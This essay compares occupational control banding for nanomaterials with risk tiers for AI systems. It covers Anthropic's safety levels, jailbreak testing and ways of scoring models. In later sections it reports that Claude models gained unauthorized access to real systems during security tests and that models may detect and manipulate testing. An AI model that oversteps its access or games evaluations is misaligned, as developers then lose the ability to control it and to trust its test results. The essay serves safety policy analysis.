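Hans Kromhout of Utrecht University, one of control banding's most persistent critics, objected in 2002 that exposure varies over a shift, so an employer who installs controls without measuring does not know what workers breathe. He later argued that banding helps in dire conditions, where almost any control is an improvement, but that conditions in most European workplaces are intermediate, and that simple guidance there can leave workers at risk or impose very high costs on employers. He also worried that occupational hygienists would lose the ability to interpret measurements.

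Griffin and Curran (2016), both of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, answered Kromhout in *Response to Article by Prof. Hans Kromhout, Hygiene Without Numbers*. According to Kromhout's (2017) summary in *Reply to the Letter by Dr Peter Griffin and Prof. Andrew Curran*, they said he had misunderstood the agency's position. They said its guidance draws on workplace studies and helps small and medium-sized firms control specific tasks. On this account, the guidance is based on measurements, although each firm does not take its own.

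In 2009, Zalk and colleagues said critics were wrong to believe that banding abandons experts and measurement. They said it might even be better than the traditional methods for nanomaterials, given how uncertain those methods were.

That answer is convincing only for materials on which the traditional methods fail. Kromhout's objection is stronger once an exposure limit and a workable measurement exist, as they now do for some nanomaterials, because an employer who can check the air has little reason to rely on a score alone.

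Some nanomaterials now have an exposure limit and a workable way to measure exposure. Kromhout's objection is stronger for these materials, because an employer who can measure exposure has little reason to rely on a score alone.

### Use since 2020, and NIOSH's exposure bands

Banding tools are in use, but it is hard to establish how widely. In a survey that Zalk and colleagues cited in 2009, 65% of companies working with engineered nanomaterials did no risk assessment. A 2020 review, *Management of Occupational Risk Prevention of Nanomaterials Manufactured in Construction Sites*, found that no single tool dominated.

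Some institutions use the band only to inform a fuller risk assessment of a project, as UNSW, an Australian university, tells its staff to do in its checklist *Nanomaterial Risk Control Banding* (2023). Researchers have also used the CB Nanotool beyond its original purpose. *Occupational Exposure to Ultrafine Particles in Metal Additive Manufacturing* (2021) applied it to particles that metal 3D printing gives off as a by-product.

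*25 years of research and regulation*, a 2025 review of nanotechnology safety, repeats the finding that control banding tools appear protective but that more data are still needed to confirm it. The missing data include workplace measurements, inhalation studies and exposure limits that regulators accept.

NIOSH has developed a related method called occupational exposure banding, which assigns a chemical to a band of air concentrations based on its toxicity. Each band typically spans a factor of ten, and more harmful substances get lower bands. The 2017 draft gave employers a target concentration but no advice on controls. Employers can check whether they meet the target by sampling the air, so the method avoids part of Kromhout's objection.

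But the method needs more evidence than the CB Nanotool does. The draft covered nanomaterials only when there was enough toxicity data on the material or its parent. NIOSH followed it in 2021 with a draft for nanomaterials, *Approaches to Developing Occupational Exposure Limits or Bands for Engineered Nanomaterials*. For a material with no useful toxicity data, an employer still has to rely on a control banding tool or general precautions.

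## What carries over to risk tiers for AI systems

Several people have drawn lessons for AI from nanotechnology, but none from control banding. Andrew Maynard, who co-chaired a US government working group on the health and environmental effects of nanotechnology, wrote a 2023 commentary with a colleague, Dudley, which they summarized in The Conversation. They think AI policy has relied too heavily on company executives and technical experts. People in nanotechnology, by contrast, involved activists, educators and other outsiders early because they feared a backlash like the one against genetically modified crops.

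Microsoft gathered experts from eight fields to advise on testing AI, and Dionne covered nanoscience in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*. Microsoft's overview of all eight cases, *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, concludes from nanoscience and genome editing that risk thresholds are hard to set in the abstract and that risks become easier to assess once a technology has a particular use. The CB Nanotool's results fit this well, since the same nanotubes could need anything from a fume hood to specialist advice.

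NIOSH has funded work closer to workplace practice. Sadowski (2025), in *You vs. the Robot Factory*, argued that safety specialists coped with nanomaterials by recognizing that these are still chemicals and extending their existing methods. Sadowski wants them to do the same for AI at work, such as self-driving forklifts and software that assigns tasks. Sadowski and Howard (2025), in *Practical Strategies to Manage AI Hazards in the Workplace*, present this approach as a starting point for research. Their paper covers the safety of workers around AI, not tiers for the most capable models.

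Nobody appears to have applied control banding itself to AI, so the comparison below is new. The people cited in it have not endorsed it.

### Matching the parts

Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, define risk tiers as categories based on expected harm that specify in advance which safeguards will apply. Control banding has the same basic structure, and its parts have rough counterparts in AI:

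| Control banding | AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Hazard band | Dangerous capability, such as how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon |
| Exposure band | Who can use the model, how widely, and what it can reach |
| Control band | Safeguards, such as misuse filters, access limits and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) |
| Rule for unknowns | The tier a developer assumes when tests cannot settle the question |

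Capability is an imperfect match for hazard because a capability is not itself a harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts a chemical spill, which is tightly linked to illness, with AI risks, which may be linked to capabilities or areas of knowledge. To estimate the expected harm from a capability, an assessor also has to consider who would misuse it and what would stop them. Caputo and colleagues found that most AI risk management skips this step and bases thresholds only on capability tests, which are easier to run.

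Exposure is the least developed part of risk tiers for AI systems. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a policy that tied sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), to capability thresholds. The name echoes the biosafety levels that also inspired the drug industry's 1996 scheme. Like the early drug schemes, the policy based controls on the hazard without estimating exposure.

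Anthropic's current policy includes something like an exposure band. One of its thresholds covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge. This makes sense because software does physical harm only through what it controls or influences. But exposure is harder to separate from controls for AI than in a laboratory, because limiting who can use a model both lowers exposure and acts as a safeguard. A scheme that counted it in both places would credit the developer twice.

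The closest existing scheme is probably *CORTEX* (2025), which gives AI systems banded scores for factors such as technical weaknesses and the setting in which people use them. In its examples, facial recognition for public surveillance scores higher than a general-purpose assistant on all five components. One component measures gaps in the safeguards, whereas the CB Nanotool is supposed to score a task before any controls. *CORTEX* is therefore more useful for estimating the risk that remains than for choosing safeguards.

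Caputo and colleagues would define tiers with numbers where possible. In their illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. They would use scenarios where the numbers would be too uncertain, and would use capability tests only where scenarios also fail.

Caputo and colleagues also describe two ways to attach safeguards to a tier. A developer could choose any combination that lowers the estimated risk enough, or a regulator could require particular safeguards for everyone in the tier, as control banding does. They think the second approach might be better while knowledge of how well safeguards work is limited, or where regulators do not trust companies to balance cost against risk. Both conditions seem to hold now, which is a fairly good argument for fixed safeguards.

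### A rule for unknowns in practice

In May 2025 Anthropic had to choose safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4, before it knew how dangerous the model was. The threshold for its stricter ASL-3 safeguards was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 clearly outperformed an earlier model on some related tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold but could not rule it out, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

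The main safeguard was a set of classifiers. These are separate language models that screen users' messages and Claude's answers, and block a narrow range of dangerous information. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also monitored conversations afterwards, paid outsiders to find jailbreaks (prompts that get around the safeguards), and tightened the security of the model's weights. It could exempt vetted users, such as researchers, from some blocks.

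Anthropic's rule was stricter than the CB Nanotool's 75% rule, because an unresolved question about a capability threshold triggered the full safeguards for that threshold. But it applied only when a model came close to the threshold. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force from 14 May 2025 allowed the ordinary safeguards for a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model than Claude Opus 4, did not approach them, and that Opus 4 did not need the still stricter ASL-4 safeguards. Anthropic had to show that a model was safe enough for the lower tier, and it could use test results to do so.

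The precaution also had fairly small drawbacks. Anthropic expected the classifiers to add only moderate computing costs and block few legitimate requests, and it could return to the old safeguards if further tests were reassuring. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had been able to introduce the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost (Anthropic, 2026).

The company was much less confident about the higher levels. It had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, and it cited a report from RAND, a research institute, that called the highest of its security levels "currently not possible". An employer told to move from a fume hood to containment can usually buy the equipment. But if a rule for unknowns assigns an AI model to a tier whose safeguards don't exist, the developer must either hold the model back or break the rule.

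The unknowns also proved harder to resolve than Anthropic had expected. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, and an extensive laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Anthropic kept applying the safeguards in such cases, but found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for other companies and governments to act. This is a drawback of precaution, because a tier assigned when nobody knows the answer can protect people but provides little evidence of danger.

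These problems contributed to a rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), but the version effective from 8 July still pairs capability or usage thresholds with safeguards. For models that could help people with basic technical backgrounds make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, the company plans to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds, it plans to extend that protection to more uses. It lists these plans separately from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone.

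Those recommendations no longer assign fixed safety levels. They call for developers to make a strong argument that a model is safe, because Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests or safeguards will be needed. This resembles the top band of COSHH Essentials or the CB Nanotool, where the user calls in a specialist instead of taking controls from the table. A chemical specialist can usually draw on established methods, but the methods for the most capable AI models are still under development.

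### A toy example: adding up or taking the worst

The banding tools for nanomaterials differed mainly in whether they added findings together or based the band on the most serious one, and this choice matters at least as much for AI.

Suppose a scheme rates a model in four areas: biology, cyberattacks, manipulation and automated AI research. In each area, a high rating scores 25 points, a medium rating 12.5, a low rating 0 and an unknown 18.75, following the 75% rule. The total falls into one of the CB Nanotool's four severity bands.

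| Ratings | Total | Band from adding up | Tier if the worst rating decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One high, three low | 25 | lowest | highest |
| Four medium | 50 | second lowest | middle |
| Four unknown | 75 | second highest | depends on the rule for unknowns |
| One high, three unknown | 81.25 | highest | highest |

When the points are added, a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but is harmless in the other three areas gets the lowest band. A model of moderate concern in all four areas scores twice as high, and an untested model scores three times as high. Adding is the wrong method here because low ratings in other areas don't reduce the biological danger.

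Using the worst rating to set the tier fixes this, but it may put nearly every advanced model in the top tier, as the ISO and ANSES tools did with all six nanomaterials. A better option is to assign safeguards separately for each area. A high rating in biology would then require strong filters for biology, without restricting harmless work on computer security. Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers worked somewhat like this. But some safeguards can't be divided by area. A thief who steals a model's weights gets all its capabilities at once, so the developer should base protection of the weights on the worst rating.

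### Safeguards have no equivalent of airflow physics

NIOSH's confidence in ventilation came from the physics of airflow. In Safety+Health's *A look at control banding*, T.J. Lentz of NIOSH says control banding is based on the ideas that there are only a few kinds of control and that "many problems have been met and solved before".

The first pillar may hold for AI, since safeguards against misuse also fall into a few kinds. The second mostly doesn't, because people, unlike particles in a fume hood, look for gaps in the controls and can share what they find. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that no classifier is perfect and that testers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which it then found ways to fix.

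A defender of AI tiers can reply that a safeguard doesn't need a physical theory if people can test it often enough. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives this some support. The company set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward program combined. It built an automated system, compared it with reward programs run between April and September 2026, and recorded the goal as complete in October. Lentz likewise stresses that employers should check their controls after installing them.

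The reply is reasonably convincing for misuse filters, but much less so for loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developer's intentions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' plans for managing risks and found that safeguards against loss of control were the weakest area of risk treatment, with a median score of 6%. Caputo and colleagues add that if attackers can remove the safeguards, an extremely capable model may belong in an unacceptable tier whatever safeguards its developer adds. The CB Nanotool has no such tier, since even its highest level doesn't prohibit the work.

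### A model may behave differently in a test

A powder is as dusty in a test chamber as on the bench if it is handled the same way, but an AI model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. Anthropic's July 2026 policy warns that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing", and the company's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

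Good results therefore deserve less weight than bad ones. Banding can accommodate this, as the CB Nanotool shows by treating good and bad findings unequally. Caputo and colleagues propose safety buffers to keep borderline models out of the lower tier. The buffers would be wider where measurement is less reliable and where the stakes are higher.

The right width for a buffer is harder to determine. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer to allow for growth in the scale of its models. In its record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reports that by October 2024 its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. In February 2026 it added that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like.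 If developers discount good results heavily enough to be safe, most strong models will end up in the top tiers, and developers will learn little from the tiers about which model needs more care.

### Harm and competition beyond one workplace

Control banding protects the people in or near a room, and its users can monitor the air afterwards and upgrade the ventilation if needed. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19, when improving the controls afterwards would be too late.

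A model can cause harm outside the organization that developed it even if no one outside has access to it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were intentionally run without their cyber safeguards, and they reached the internet because of a mistake in an outside company's test setup. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave the model Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorized actions there.

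The CB Nanotool puts a dust-free task in its lowest exposure band, but an AI scheme should not do the same with an unreleased model. Anthropic expects the near-term danger from misaligned AI to be mainly inside AI companies, where a model could influence how developers train and test its successors.

Better factors could deal with part of the problem. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) proposes classifying uses by how reversible an error would be, the type of risk, and the sensitivity of the sector. Biosafety levels show that a tiered scheme can deal with hazards that might spread outside the building.

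But no scoring factor solves the problem of competition. A fume hood protects the workers who use it whatever a rival laboratory does, while safeguards on one AI model do much less for the public if another company releases an equally capable model without them. Anthropic gave this as a reason for separating its own plans from its industry recommendations, because a company that paused alone might leave the developers with the weakest protections to set the pace of development. The argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep developing AI, but the underlying point is sound, and it favours tiers that apply to every developer.

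### Developers rate their own models

AI developers often write the thresholds, run the tests, choose the tier and sell the product. Employers who use COSHH Essentials also rate their own tasks, but they don't rate the hazard itself. Caputo and colleagues warn that competition will put the most pressure on AI companies to cut corners with the most capable systems, which also pose the most risk.

In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3 for Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders in general. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. Anthropic called the revision minor, and there may have been good reasons for it, but an outsider can't easily tell a sensible correction from a company adjusting the requirement to fit the controls it has, which users of the CB Nanotool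 are also tempted to do.

Outside review is the obvious remedy, and it is developing. Anthropic's policy now requires outside review for some of its risk reports, and the company says third parties would ideally decide whether a developer's safety argument is adequate. In GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, outside analysts welcome the risk reports but note that they still rely largely on self-reporting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training.

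Control banding for nanomaterials is a weak model for independent validation, since the CB Nanotool's developers did most of its validation themselves. But they had less money at stake than a company deciding whether it may release its main product.

### Models change faster than tiers

A carbon nanotube studied in 2009 has the same properties today, so a toxicology study can take years and still be useful. But Anthropic found that its biological laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. AI risk tiers also change more often than those for nanomaterials. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, while researchers were still using the 2009 version of the CB Nanotool in 2023.

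Caputo and colleagues would address this by assigning tiers repeatedly. A developer would forecast a model's tier before training, from the computing power and data it plans to use, and then test the model during and after training. After release, the developer would reassess the model if somebody found a new jailbreak or a way to make it more capable. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* adds triggers set in advance, so that certain incidents or signs of misuse would automatically lead to stricter access controls, independent review or suspension.

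These additions are sensible, but they work only if testing keeps up. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six because rushed tests were of lower quality, which can make the tiers less accurate. However, a longer interval can leave the tiers out of date.

The remaining option is to slow releases. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace. NIOSH did not ask for anything comparable in 2009 because employers could already buy ventilation that would probably work.
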